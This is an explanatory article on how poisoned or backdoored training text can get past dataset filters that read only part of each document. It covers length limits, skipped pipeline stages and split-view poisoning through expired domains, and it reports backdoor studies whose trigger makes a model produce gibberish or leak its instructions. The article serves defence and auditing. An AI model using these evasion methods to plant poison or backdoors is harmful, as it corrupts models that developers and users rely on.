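# How poisoned training data can pass dataset filters through text the filters do not read

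## How training data are screened, and what a poisoned example is

A large language model learns by predicting trillions of words of text, most of which comes from public web pages that nobody vets when they are published. The companies and institutes that train models therefore screen the text first, with programs that remove spam, gibberish, duplicates and sometimes dangerous material. A filter is any rule or classifier that decides whether a document enters the training set. A classifier here is a small model trained on labeled examples to score each document.

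Screening matters for security as well as quality because anyone can publish a web page, including someone who wants to change how future models behave. Whether a filter stops such a page depends partly on what the filter reads. Many filters score a shortened, converted or averaged version of a document, but the model learns from the whole text. Poisoned text that is left out of the scored version, or diluted in it, can therefore reach the model.

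### From web page to training sequence

A hobbyist's web page on how to straighten a bent bicycle wheel can enter a training set through a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. Crawlers often fetch pages for Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the next steps in unusual detail, including each one's running time. The institute's team started from 252.6 billion documents in 104 snapshots.

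The crawler has saved HTML, in which the advice about the wheel sits among menus, scripts and cookie notices. An extractor turns this into plain text and tries to keep only the main content. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found that Common Crawl's own plain-text files kept too much menu text, and that models trained on the output of a more careful extractor scored better. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), open-source extractors also often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so the developer Reflection wrote its own for the 245 billion pages behind its Beam model.

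Then come the rules. Most are crude counts: how long the text is, how many of its characters are letters, how often it repeats itself. Language identification usually falls to fastText, a very fast classifier that looks at which words and fragments occur and pays little attention to their order. Both the FineWeb and the Olmo 3 teams kept a page only if fastText gave English a score of at least 0.65. In *Olmo 3* the steps removed the following:

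| Step | Documents removed (billions) | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Web address on a blocklist | 2.3 | 1.7% |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 | 8.0% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 56.5 | 4.1% |
| Heavy internal repetition | 32.1 | 31.4% |
| Nothing left after deleting boilerplate lines | 7.1 | 10.0% |
| Not English | 6.2 | 14.3% |
| Too many questionable sentences | 9.3 | 5.9% |
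| Quality classifier (scores only) | 0 | 24.6% |

About 15 percent of the documents passed this part of the pipeline. The bicycle page probably passes if it consists of paragraphs, but it may not if it is mostly a parts list, because one FineWeb rule drops any page on which at least 67 percent of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. The boilerplate step removes documents and also edits them, deleting lines with phrases such as "items in cart".

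Removing duplicates shrinks the pool again. *Olmo 3* first compared hashes, short fingerprints computed from the whole text, and kept one copy of each identical document, which cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. To find near-copies, most pipelines use a looser test called MinHash. In the FineWeb version, a program breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, applies 112 hash functions to every run and keeps the smallest value from each function. The probability that two documents have the same value for a given function equals their similarity *s*, the share of five-word runs they have in common. The program sorts the 112 values into 14 groups of eight and declares a match if all eight agree in at least one group, so the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That chance is 77 percent at a similarity of 75 percent and nearly 99 percent at 85 percent, but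 only about 5 percent at 50 percent. The step is therefore effective against mass copying but does little about pages that merely share a theme. It left *Olmo 3* with 9.8 billion documents. A last pass removed passages repeated within and across documents, which cut the remaining text by 14 percent.

Learned classifiers then score the remaining documents. The Olmo 3 team sorted the pool into 24 topics and ranked the documents within each topic by a quality score. In the report's example, the method drops the bottom 40 percent of a topic and includes the top 5 percent seven times in the training set, so a highly rated page has more chances to influence the model.

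Finally, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units a model processes, which are typically words or parts of words. Packing then joins the tokenized documents into sequences of fixed length. These were 8,192 tokens long in the main training of Olmo 3 and 16,384 for Beam. Developers may extend the context window, the longest stretch of tokens a model can take in at once, far beyond this length late in training. Beam's context window is one million tokens. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final Olmo 3 mix, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with.

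### Thresholds, errors and two kinds of filter

A classifier gives each document a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the minimum score for keeping a document. Changing the threshold can change a dataset drastically. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational pages that Penedo and colleagues selected from FineWeb with a classifier that scores pages from 0 to 5. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

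A filter misclassifies some documents wherever its threshold is set. When the filter is meant to keep bad documents out, a false positive is a good document that it removes, and a false negative is a bad one that it lets through. (Papers on filters that select good text may reverse these terms, since their "positive" is a good document.) False positives can be very common. When Reflection's team applied a widely used set of quality rules to technical web text that it had already chosen to keep, the rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens, depending on the field. Such losses give developers a reason to loosen a filter, but a looser filter lets more bad documents through.

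FineWeb-Edu was made with an inclusion filter, which keeps only documents that look good. An exclusion filter keeps everything except documents that look harmful. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an exclusion filter that Anthropic built to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document in a training set, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the remainder. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing yields 25 percent, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless subjects.

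An exclusion filter admits any document it doesn't recognize as bad. An inclusion filter is stricter against junk because it requires positive signs of quality, but a fluent, well-formatted page with one false claim also shows those signs.

Chen and colleagues measured their classifiers' accuracy on test documents that a language model had written. The most accurate classifier made the outcome slightly worse when they added it to the pipeline as a second check. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A filter's error rates hold for the documents on which they were measured, and those are unlikely to include an attacker's documents.

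### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training document that someone has planted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. Some poisoning changes the model's behavior for every user. Other poisoning installs a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular string, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker intended.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four attacks. They trained models of up to seven billion parameters from scratch on data that included 0.1 percent poisoned examples, then gave them the usual further training to be helpful and harmless assistants. One attack needed no trigger and planted false beliefs, such as that California is larger than Texas, or a preference for one brand of printer. The other three were backdoors meant to make a model produce gibberish,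 repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. All the attacks except the one for harmful requests survived the later training, and the gibberish attack did so even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the models with the gibberish backdoor looked just like clean ones. Ordinary testing of a finished model may therefore reveal nothing, which is the best argument for screening data in advance.

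Some attackers want only to degrade a model's general quality, and they already operate openly. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of generative AI run on their websites. One service sends crawlers text and code that look normal but are wrong, and its output has reached Common Crawl. A related tool traps crawlers in endless generated text, and one of its pages turned up in FineWeb.

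The open web is thus one entry point, and an attacker can target pages that datasets already draw on. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and that many of the domains on those lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve new content. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two large datasets. Wikipedia moderators revert vandalism within minutes on average, but copies of the encyclopedia are made on a predictable schedule, and an edit made just before a copy stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size at the time.

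The other way poisoned examples can get in is through contributed data for fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training on selected examples that adapts a model to a task. Developers often download such data, or whole partly trained models, from strangers. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned data or models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Unlike a web crawl, a fine-tuning set is small enough for people to inspect, and large companies often check their own by hand.

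### Filters for quality, at a price

The public pipelines do little to address any of this. To choose their filtering rules, Penedo and colleagues compared statistics of better and worse web text, derived 16 candidate rules, trained small models on the filtered data, and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores most. This is a sensible way to find text that makes a model more capable, but they did not test what happens when a text's author knows the rules. Zhang and Jiang's team explicitly state the underlying assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content.

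Reflection's measure of a good filter makes the mismatch easy to see. Its team had a language model rate sample documents from 0 to 4 and defined a filter's efficiency as

*e* = (mean rating of what the filter keeps − mean rating before filtering) ÷ share of tokens removed.

A filter scores well if it discards little and raises the average a lot. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, but removing them from a pool of 97 billion, the size of Reflection's after exact deduplication, would not measurably change the average, especially if they were well written. A team that tuned its filters by this measure alone would have no reason to prefer one that removed them. Exclusion filters such as Anthropic's are closer to a security tool, but Anthropic's is designed to find dangerous knowledge, and most text containing such knowledge was not written to evade a filter.

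Cost makes better screening difficult. The rule and scoring steps in the table above took about 1,030 hours on rented machines and cost roughly $11,300, or about four and a half cents per million documents. If a language model could judge each document for a hundredth of a cent, screening the same 252.6 billion documents would cost about $25 million. Chen and colleagues found that a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was their best classifier on the synthetic test but was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model that scored almost as well. fastText would have been orders of magnitude cheaper still.

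Designers reduce this expense in several ways. They first run tests that need little computation. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German model for phones, describes a pipeline that sorts pages by language while still downloading them. Designers also train small models on the ratings of large ones. For FineWeb-Edu, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 rated 460,000 pages, and a small classifier trained on those ratings scored everything else, which still took 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The order of the steps also matters, because later filters have fewer documents to read. At the same hypothetical hundredth of a cent per document, reading the 9.7 billion documents left in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication would cost about $1 million, which a large developer could afford. The case for filters that need little computation is therefore very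 strong at the start of a pipeline and weaker at the end.

Developers can also save money by having the filter read only part of each document. To screen 156 million academic PDFs for personal information, the Olmo 3 team showed one language model only the first page of each document and another only the first 5,000 characters.

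## The difference between what a filter reads and what a model learns from

A 50-page PDF contains roughly 100,000 characters. A filter model that reads only the first 5,000 therefore judges the whole file on about a twentieth of the text that a language model would later train on.

Let *d* be the raw document, such as the HTML of the hobbyist's bicycle page as the crawler saved it. The model trains on *t*(*d*), the text that remains after the developer's extraction and editing. The filter scores *v*(*d*), the version of the document produced by any extraction, conversion and cutting of its own. If *f* is the scoring rule, the pipeline compares *f*(*v*(*d*)) with a threshold to decide whether to keep the document.

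A passage of *t*(*d*) is unread if no change to it can change *f*(*v*(*d*)). Suppose two documents *d* and *d*′ differ only in a passage that the filter's view leaves out. Then *v*(*d*) = *v*(*d*′), and every possible *f* gives them the same score, whether it is a word count or a large language model. A better classifier can't fix this, so the developer has to change *v*. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) noted the same problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* for malware scanners that clip large files to a fixed size, since a harmful program and a harmless version of it can look identical after clipping.

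### Three kinds of gap, and a fourth case

Suppose the bicycle page has grown into a long guide and the filter reads only the first 5,000 characters. The filter never reaches the chapter on spoke tension at the end, so the author could replace that chapter with a lasagna recipe without changing the page's score.

The filter reads misread text in a different form from the one the model learns from. *CCNet* (2019), which describes a pipeline for web text, gives a harmless example. To find repeated paragraphs, the pipeline first lowercases the text, replaces numbers with a placeholder and removes punctuation and accents. This is sensible when two copies of a page differ only in a date. But the filter also treats "tighten the spoke by 1 turn" and "tighten the spoke by 9 turns" as the same paragraph, even though it reads every sentence and only one of the two is good advice.

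Outweighed text lowers the score, but the rest of the document keeps it above the threshold. For example, a filter might rate each paragraph from 0 to 4 and keep pages with a mean of at least 3. If nine paragraphs earn a 4 and one paragraph of gibberish earns a 0, the mean is 3.6 and the page stays in. The filter read every paragraph in this example. The fault lies in *f*, which combined the ratings badly, and a rule based on the lowest rating would have caught the gibberish.

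In a fourth case, the filter reads all of the poison correctly, but the poison looks innocent. For example, a clear, friendly paragraph might tell cyclists to loosen the spokes they should tighten. Making *v*(*d*) equal to *t*(*d*) does not help, because the filter already had the whole paragraph. Catching the error would require some knowledge of wheels or a reason to distrust the page's author. In one real instance, a public code filter kept nearly all of the deliberately faulty code that Zhang and colleagues collected from an anti-AI service. Other poison is conspicuous. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), which describes an indirect way to plant backdoors, a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned example as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make the poison stealthy.

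Someone auditing a filter can tell these cases apart by experiment, up to a point. If replacing a passage changes the score, the filter reads it. If the score doesn't move, the passage may be unread, but the auditor may also have tried the wrong replacements, so it is worth inspecting the code that builds *v*(*d*). To separate outweighed text from innocent-looking text, the auditor can score the passage alone. Outweighed text should do badly without its surroundings, and innocent-looking text should still pass. (A classifier trained on whole pages may be unreliable on a single paragraph, so this test is rough.)

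The second test would be useful for a result in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). They replaced readers' comments in archived web pages with short poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the Olmo 3 filters. About 5.5 percent of the pages passed, compared with 7.2 percent with the original comments, a difference they did not consider significant. The rest of the page may have outweighed the comment in the filters' scores, or the poisoned comment may have resembled an ordinary one. A developer would need to know which, because splitting pages into smaller pieces before scoring could help only in the first case.

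### Cases that strain the definitions

The notation uses a single document *d*, but a web address can lead to different documents at different times. Some datasets are lists of addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. In the attack that Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, the people who compile the list see one version of the content, *d*₀, and those who download it later may get another, *d*₁. The filter's score is then *f*(*v*(*d*₀)), while the model trains on *t*(*d*₁). Even a filter that read every character of *d*₀ would not have read *d*₁, because it ran before the content changed.

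This gap can exist before a dataset is released. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1 percent of its images were on expired domains that someone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. The list of images had taken nearly a year to compile, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a hash, or fingerprint, of each item, so that the download program can discard whatever doesn't match. Several large datasets have since adopted this remedy. It fully protects against split-view poisoning, but it can discard a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would have thrown out the other 1.8 million, many presumably just resized or saved in a new format. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would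 keep more images, but an attacker could craft an image to match it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the warning about expired domains and recommends continuous checks of provenance, the record of where a document came from and who could have changed it.

Common Crawl stores page content, so a developer who filters and trains on the stored copy uses the same content for both. A human reviewer who opens the original address in a browser may still see different content. Zhang and colleagues report that some website operators send only crawlers to a poisoning service, while ordinary visitors see the normal page. Reviewers should therefore look at the stored copy.

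Wikipedia's moderators also act as a filter, but they face the reverse problem, because a snapshot may capture an edit before they review it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English articles in a snapshot, ignoring bans and limits on editing. They suggest holding each snapshot back and applying the moderators' corrections before release. They estimate that moderators undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes.

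A filter can read every word on a page, in the sense that replacing any of them could change its score, and still miss their order. The simplest fast classifiers work this way. They score a page from its word counts, so "the rim bent the spoke" and "the spoke bent the rim" get the same score, even though the model trains on the full sentences.

The boundary between *v* and *f* is partly a matter of convention. One could assign the counting to *f* and say that the filter's view was complete but the classifier used it badly. It still matters whether retraining could help. A word counter will never separate those two sentences, whatever examples it is trained on. A classifier that takes in whole sentences but has never learned which way to turn a spoke could in principle learn it. Without this distinction, every false negative would count as a gap in the filter's reading, and the term would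 no longer be useful.

Some text that the filter does not read is harmless because the model does not train on it either. Most advertisements on web pages are loaded by scripts that run after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. Graf and colleagues found empty slots in the saved pages where the advertisements would have been. The advertisements' text is then in neither *v*(*d*) nor *t*(*d*), so there is no gap. The 28 percent of comments that the text extractor dropped are also harmless if the filter and the training run both use the extractor's output. But if a developer trained on pages from a crawler that runs scripts and relied on filter scores computed from Common Crawl's copies, the model could train on advertisements that the filter did not read.

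The last difficulty concerns documents that never reach a classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter for biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms and sends only documents with at least two of them to a classifier. The other 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents stay in the dataset without further review. Their text is unread by the classifier but not by the pipeline as a whole, because the first program searched every document, and adding two listed terms to any of them would have sent it to the classifier. This is an extreme case of misreading, because the pipeline reduced each of these documents to a count of listed terms.

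How much this difference matters depends on the filter's purpose. In tests, the list caught about 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, so few of those would get past the filter at this stage. It does not protect against poison on other subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues did not design it to. Developers can also exempt a source from a filter. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on pretraining backdoors, point out that the developers of the early OLMo models did not screen Wikipedia articles for toxicity. The toxicity filter therefore did not read anything that editors wrote there.

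When a pipeline has several stages, it is best to define *f* as the pipeline's final decision and to identify separately which text each stage reads.

### An older version of the problem

Network engineers ran into this mismatch in the 1990s. They had installed monitors that copied incoming traffic and searched it for strings known from earlier attacks. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued that this method had a basic flaw, because data travel in packets and the monitor has to predict how the receiving computer will reassemble them. If the monitor reassembles them differently, it searches different text from what the computer receives.

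Ptacek and Newsham described two such errors. In an insertion, the monitor accepts data that the computer rejects, so a monitor searching for "cat" might read "coat". In an evasion, the computer accepts data that the monitor rejects, so the monitor might read only "ct". A stricter monitor is less prone to insertion but more prone to evasion, so it has to be exactly as strict as the computer it protects. They tested four popular products and found ways to elude all of them. None could detect the test attack in traffic split into fragments, which is routine on the internet.

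Some of these faults were simple bugs. Others could not be fixed within the monitor alone, because two computers could legitimately reassemble the same packets into different data. Windows NT and Linux, for example, handled some overlapping fragments differently. In such cases, the monitor needed what Ptacek and Newsham called "a secondary source of information", such as a record of which operating system each computer ran.

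A dataset filter should read the same text that the model trains on. Evasion corresponds to text that the model trains on but the filter does not read, and insertion to text that the filter scores but the model never gets, such as a paragraph that a later step deletes. Because deleted text can improve a page's score, there is good reason to score documents after the final edit.

Developers are better placed than the network engineers were because they control both the filter and the training run, and can give both the same text. They can also set the filter to reject any document it fails to process, whereas a passive monitor that crashes leaves the network open. An organization that publishes a filtered dataset has less control and is closer to the network engineers' position, because it can't know how each user will cut or convert the text.

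The analogy is weaker for what happens after the filter. A computer processes a request by fixed rules, and one successful request may be enough for an attacker. A training run adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each batch of text, so what the model learns from one document depends on all the others. *t*(*d*) is only the text available for the model to learn from, and a passage the filter did not read may leave no noticeable trace in the model.

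Graf and colleagues' training experiments show how much the outcome can vary. They mixed short texts favoring one of two rival companies into the training data and then measured how often the model preferred the favored company in new comparisons. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Poisoned share of training tokens | Preference after pretraining | Preference after fine-tuning on clean data |
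|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The text's effect on the model was thus large after pretraining but small after fine-tuning. At the highest dose, a smaller model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the shift through fine-tuning, while the larger model kept about 14 percent.

The effect is also far from proportional to the dose. Above 0.01 percent, more poison made almost no difference to the larger model. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar plateau with their gibberish backdoor. A dose of 0.01 percent worked about as well as 0.1 percent, and 0.001 percent was the lowest dose with a clear effect. A filter that removes nine in ten poisoned examples might therefore have almost no effect on an attack that starts at 0.1 percent, yet stop one that starts at 0.001 percent.

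## Length limits, sampling and skipped stages

Length limits are the simplest source of unread text and, because many developers publish them, the easiest to measure. If the bicycle guide is now 3,000 tokens long and a classifier reads only the first 512, the score is based on 17 percent of the text.

### Why classifiers stop early

Many filters use small models descended from BERT, a text-analysis model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned a separate code for each of the first 512 positions in its input and has none for later positions, so any program that uses it must cut or split longer texts.

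Newer models accept much longer texts, but processing time grows faster than text length. In the usual design, a model compares every token with every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A text of 8,192 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 512 but needs 256 times as many comparisons. The rest of the work grows in proportion to length, so total running time grows faster than the length but more slowly than its square. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, timed a classifier built on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT. A batch of eight texts took 206 milliseconds when each text was 512 tokens long and 2,971 milliseconds when each was 4,096 tokens long, about 14 times as long for eight times the text. Raising the limit did not increase the processing time for short texts.

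Across billions of documents, these differences determine which classifiers are practical. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, says that a BERT classifier processes about 96 documents a second and fastText about 8,880. At those rates, 6.5 billion documents would take one machine more than two years with BERT and eight and a half days with fastText. The Turkish team therefore used BERT only to label examples and trained fastText to reproduce its labels. The two classifiers agreed on 94.4 percent of new documents. fastText can process whole documents at this speed, but it uses little information about word order, so a developer with limited computing power may have to choose between analysing only the opening of each document closely and Processing the full text more crudely.

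### How much published filters read

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu scored only the first 512 tokens of each page (Ali, Brack and colleagues, *Judging Quality Across Languages*, 2025). Hugging Face, which made the dataset, confirmed this on its website after a user asked what happened to longer pages (divonysus, *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*).

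Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used the same 512-token limit in *GAPERON* when they selected web text for a family of French and English models. Their classifier processed 20,000 documents a second on a cluster and needed about 2,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for 6.5 billion documents. The sample code for NVIDIA's *nemocurator fineweb mixtral edu classifier*, another classifier of educational quality, also cuts documents off at 512 tokens, as does a classifier of mathematical pages in NVIDIA's data-curation library.

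PDFs are often much longer than web pages, and Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a dataset made from them, reports a different rule. The classifier scored the first 2,048 tokens of each document. If a document had more than 10,000 characters, the classifier also scored the last 2,048 tokens, and the higher score counted. This helps avoid rejecting a good report just because it opens with a title page and a table of contents. But the second score can only help a document pass, and the classifier does not read the middle of a long document.

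Ali and colleagues' own classifiers, JQL, read up to 8,192 tokens. The team compared this limit with one of 512 tokens on documents that people had rated for educational value. The longer limit improved the match between the classifiers' rankings and the human ones by about 7 percentage points on average, and by up to 12 for languages such as Irish and Maltese. One likely reason for the larger gain is that tokenizers tend to split less common languages into more pieces, so 512 tokens hold fewer words.

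Length limits in 2026 vary widely. *qrater-web-base-v1.0* (2026), a classifier of web pages, reads up to 4,096 tokens of a page and ignores the rest. Its underlying model can handle about 32,000, but the developers trained the classifier on no more than 4,096. The models in *propella-1* (2026), which label documents for 18 properties, read up to 64,000 tokens, and their developers chose the design partly because it can handle inputs that long.

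The table applies these limits to the bicycle guide and to the 50-page PDF from the previous section, which has roughly 25,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Text it reads | Share of the 3,000-token guide | Share of the 25,000-token PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, Gaperon | First 512 tokens | 17% | 2% |
| FinePDFs | First 2,048 tokens, plus last 2,048 if long | 100% | 16% |
| qrater | First 4,096 tokens | 100% | 16% |
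| JQL | First 8,192 tokens | 100% | 33% |
| propella-1 | Up to about 64,000 tokens | 100% | 100% |

Counting documents can understate how much these limits matter. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web pages, over 90 percent of documents have fewer than 4,000 tokens, so a filter with a 4,096-token limit would read them in full. But the remaining documents contain a disproportionate share of the text. A developer can calculate the maximum share of text a filter covers from its limit and the average document length. The pretraining set that O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance* has about 500 billion tokens in 410 million documents, an average of 1,220 tokens per document. A classifier that reads at most 512 tokens of each would cover at most 42 percent of the text. The true figure would be lower because many documents are shorter than 512 tokens.

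Common Crawl shortens large files before any filter runs, and until 2025 it kept only the first megabyte of each. In one 2023 crawl, this affected about 2 percent of web pages and 25.6 percent of PDFs. As with the advertisements that Common Crawl does not save, the missing text does no harm if the developer filters and trains on the same copy. Hugging Face downloaded many of the affected PDFs again, then filtered them. If it had relied on scores computed from the shortened copies, the filters would not have read the recovered pages.

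### The score does not reveal the cut

Khan and T directly tested how a length limit affects a classifier. Their classifier, Laya, is a general-purpose model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, but it has the same 512-token limit as many dataset filters. They placed short texts with known answers, such as reports of a hardware fault, at chosen positions in long documents of irrelevant filler. When the decisive text lay beyond the limit, the classifier was right 26.4 percent of the time, about the same as the 27.0 percent expected from guessing.

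The classifier's confidence averaged 0.57 whether or not the decisive text had been cut, and it distinguished the two cases no better than chance. The software flags every document it shortens, including those that lost only filler. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem either, because none of the 1,221 texts in the original test sets was long enough to reach the limit. A team that tests its filter on short examples could miss the same problem.

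The classifier can also read fewer tokens of a document than its nominal limit. In Laya, the question and the possible answers share the 512 tokens with the document, which left 444 to 485 tokens for the text in these experiments. A long list of answers could reduce that to as few as 319. An auditor should therefore have the pipeline record how many tokens each document had and how many of them the classifier received.

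Raising the limit may not be enough. Even when the decisive text was inside the window, the original classifier was right 60 percent of the time if that text came first and only 38 percent of the time if it followed 100 tokens of filler. Extending the window from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised overall accuracy by 6.2 points for the original classifier and by 21.6 points for a version that Khan and T had trained on long documents. This training helped less with an unfamiliar kind of filler, and not at all when the filler consisted of examples from the other tasks. A developer who raises a filter's limit should retrain the filter on long documents and test it on passages in many positions and with varied surrounding text.

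### The case for reading only the start

Most documents have one author, one subject and one style, so the opening is often a good guide to the rest. It is sometimes better than the rest and sometimes worse, but these errors tend to cancel out over millions of documents, so a developer who wants to raise a dataset's average quality can tolerate them.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this argument in *Which Long Documents Matter?*. To find documents that would teach a model to use very long contexts, they scored each document by the share of its tokens that become much easier to predict when a model has access to text from much earlier in the document. They selected documents using scores from the first 128,000 tokens, then again using only the first 64,000, and trained a model on each selection.

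The shorter reading took 7.25 seconds per document and the full one took 16.55, but the resulting models were almost equally good, so reading more would have been wasteful for this purpose. Their average scores were identical on one set of tests and differed by 0.2 points at the longest length on another. Reading the second half of the span was no better than reading the first, and eight scattered stretches had no consistent advantage over one continuous stretch.

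The opening has to be long enough. When Jia and colleagues used only the first 16,000 tokens, the score at the longest length in the first set of tests fell from 50.0 to 46.1. Ali and colleagues' gain from reading more text also suggests that 512 tokens is too short a sample for many ordinary documents.

This evidence does not cover authors who arrange a document with the filter in mind. The argument for reading the start depends on the opening resembling the rest, which the author controls. Reordering the chapters of the bicycle guide would leave the average quality of its text unchanged but might change its score. The errors also no longer cancel out, because an author trying to pass the filter will submit only documents whose openings are better than what follows. In Jia and colleagues' tests, 76 to 92 percent of the documents selected on the basis of their first half would also have been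 selected on the basis of the whole span. Those were ordinary documents, so the figure does not limit how much the two halves of a deliberately written one can differ.

An attacker may benefit from a filter's length limit without knowing about it. Readers' comments usually appear below an article, so a filter that reads only the start of a page will tend to miss text added by strangers and keep the page because the article passes. But in ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict the tokens at the end of a document just as it does those at the beginning.

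### Reading at random

A filter can take away the author's control over what it reads by choosing a stretch of the document at random. A stretch of fixed length that a classifier scores at one time is called a window. In the 3,000-token guide, a 512-token window can start at any of

3,000 − 512 + 1 = 2,489 positions.

Suppose the guide has a 100-token poisoned passage somewhere in its interior, at least 412 tokens from either end. A window contains the whole passage if it starts at one of

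512 − 100 + 1 = 413 positions.

The chance that one random window contains the passage is therefore 413 ÷ 2,489, or about 17 percent. This is roughly the same as the share of the document that the window covers. For three independent windows, the chance that at least one contains the passage is

1 − (1 − 0.166)³ ≈ 42 percent.

Each additional window adds less because the windows increasingly overlap. A 95 percent chance of containing the passage would take 17 windows, or 8,704 tokens of reading, almost three times the length of the document. Eight overlapping windows at regular intervals would always contain the passage, with less than half as much reading.

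Random windows are also less likely to cover the ends of a document. Only one of the 2,489 possible windows contains all of the last 100 tokens. A developer can correct this by always reading both ends as well, or by letting a window that runs off the end continue at the beginning. The positions must also be hard to predict. If published code picks the same positions every time, an attacker can work out which parts the filter will skip.

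Random reading is therefore a weak way to remove poisoned documents one by one, but a much better way to detect that an attack has occurred. Suppose an attacker plants 20 documents like this one and the filter reads a single random window in each. On average, the window will contain the passage in only about three of them, but the chance that this happens in at least one is 97 percent. If the classifier recognizes the passage and someone investigates, they may find the others through a shared source or similar wording. If the pipeline only deletes the flagged document, most of the poisoned documents remain in the dataset.

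Random sampling is practical even in very large pipelines. Hugging Face decided which PDFs needed compute-intensive image-to-text conversion by running a classifier on eight random pages of each file and some properties of the whole document.

### Stages that most documents skip

A pipeline's best classifier may also never read some documents at all, because a simpler test screens them first, usually to save compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, that test was a term search, and about 90 percent of documents skipped the classifier.

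O'Brien and colleagues chose a term search because it needs no graphics processors and is easy to divide among many machines. With the search running first, all the filtering, including preparing the classifier, used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. In tests, only 44 to 58 percent of the documents that the search flagged belonged to the target category. The classifier was there to keep the others in the dataset, but it could not catch documents that the search had missed.

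In what O'Brien and colleagues call the weak filter, the classifier had an even smaller part. For the main pretraining data, the team discarded every flagged document without running the classifier on it. The classifier checked flagged documents only in the smaller set used for the last stage of training, which came to about 8.3 million of the nearly 500 million documents in the two sets. The results support this choice for the team's purpose. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent, a model trained on data filtered by the search alone scored 35.4 percent, and the weak-filter model scored 34.0 percent. On a second version of the test, without the answer choices in the prompt, the search alone did somewhat better than the weak filter. The weak-filter model also did better than the search-only model on general knowledge.

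Saving compute may be a weaker reason for skipping the classifier than it seems. In the most thorough version of the pipeline, the classifier read the flagged documents in both sets, about 8.6 percent of the total. The compute O'Brien and colleagues report for this suggests that reading every document would have taken about 3 percent as much compute as training the model, if flagged documents are typical in length. They are probably longer than average, so the true figure would be lower. A developer who filters a far larger pool than it trains on would need more compute, and a classifier that reads everything will also flag more harmless documents by mistake. Even so, 3 percent is not obviously too much for a security measure.

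O'Brien and colleagues' classifier read only a few documents, but it read those in full. It took in up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so the program split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran their small classifier on every document, without a simpler test to screen them first. They also tried flagging documents by a list of dangerous names alongside the classifier, but this brought no consistent improvement. They do not report how the classifier handled documents longer than it could read at once, so how much of those documents it read is unknown.

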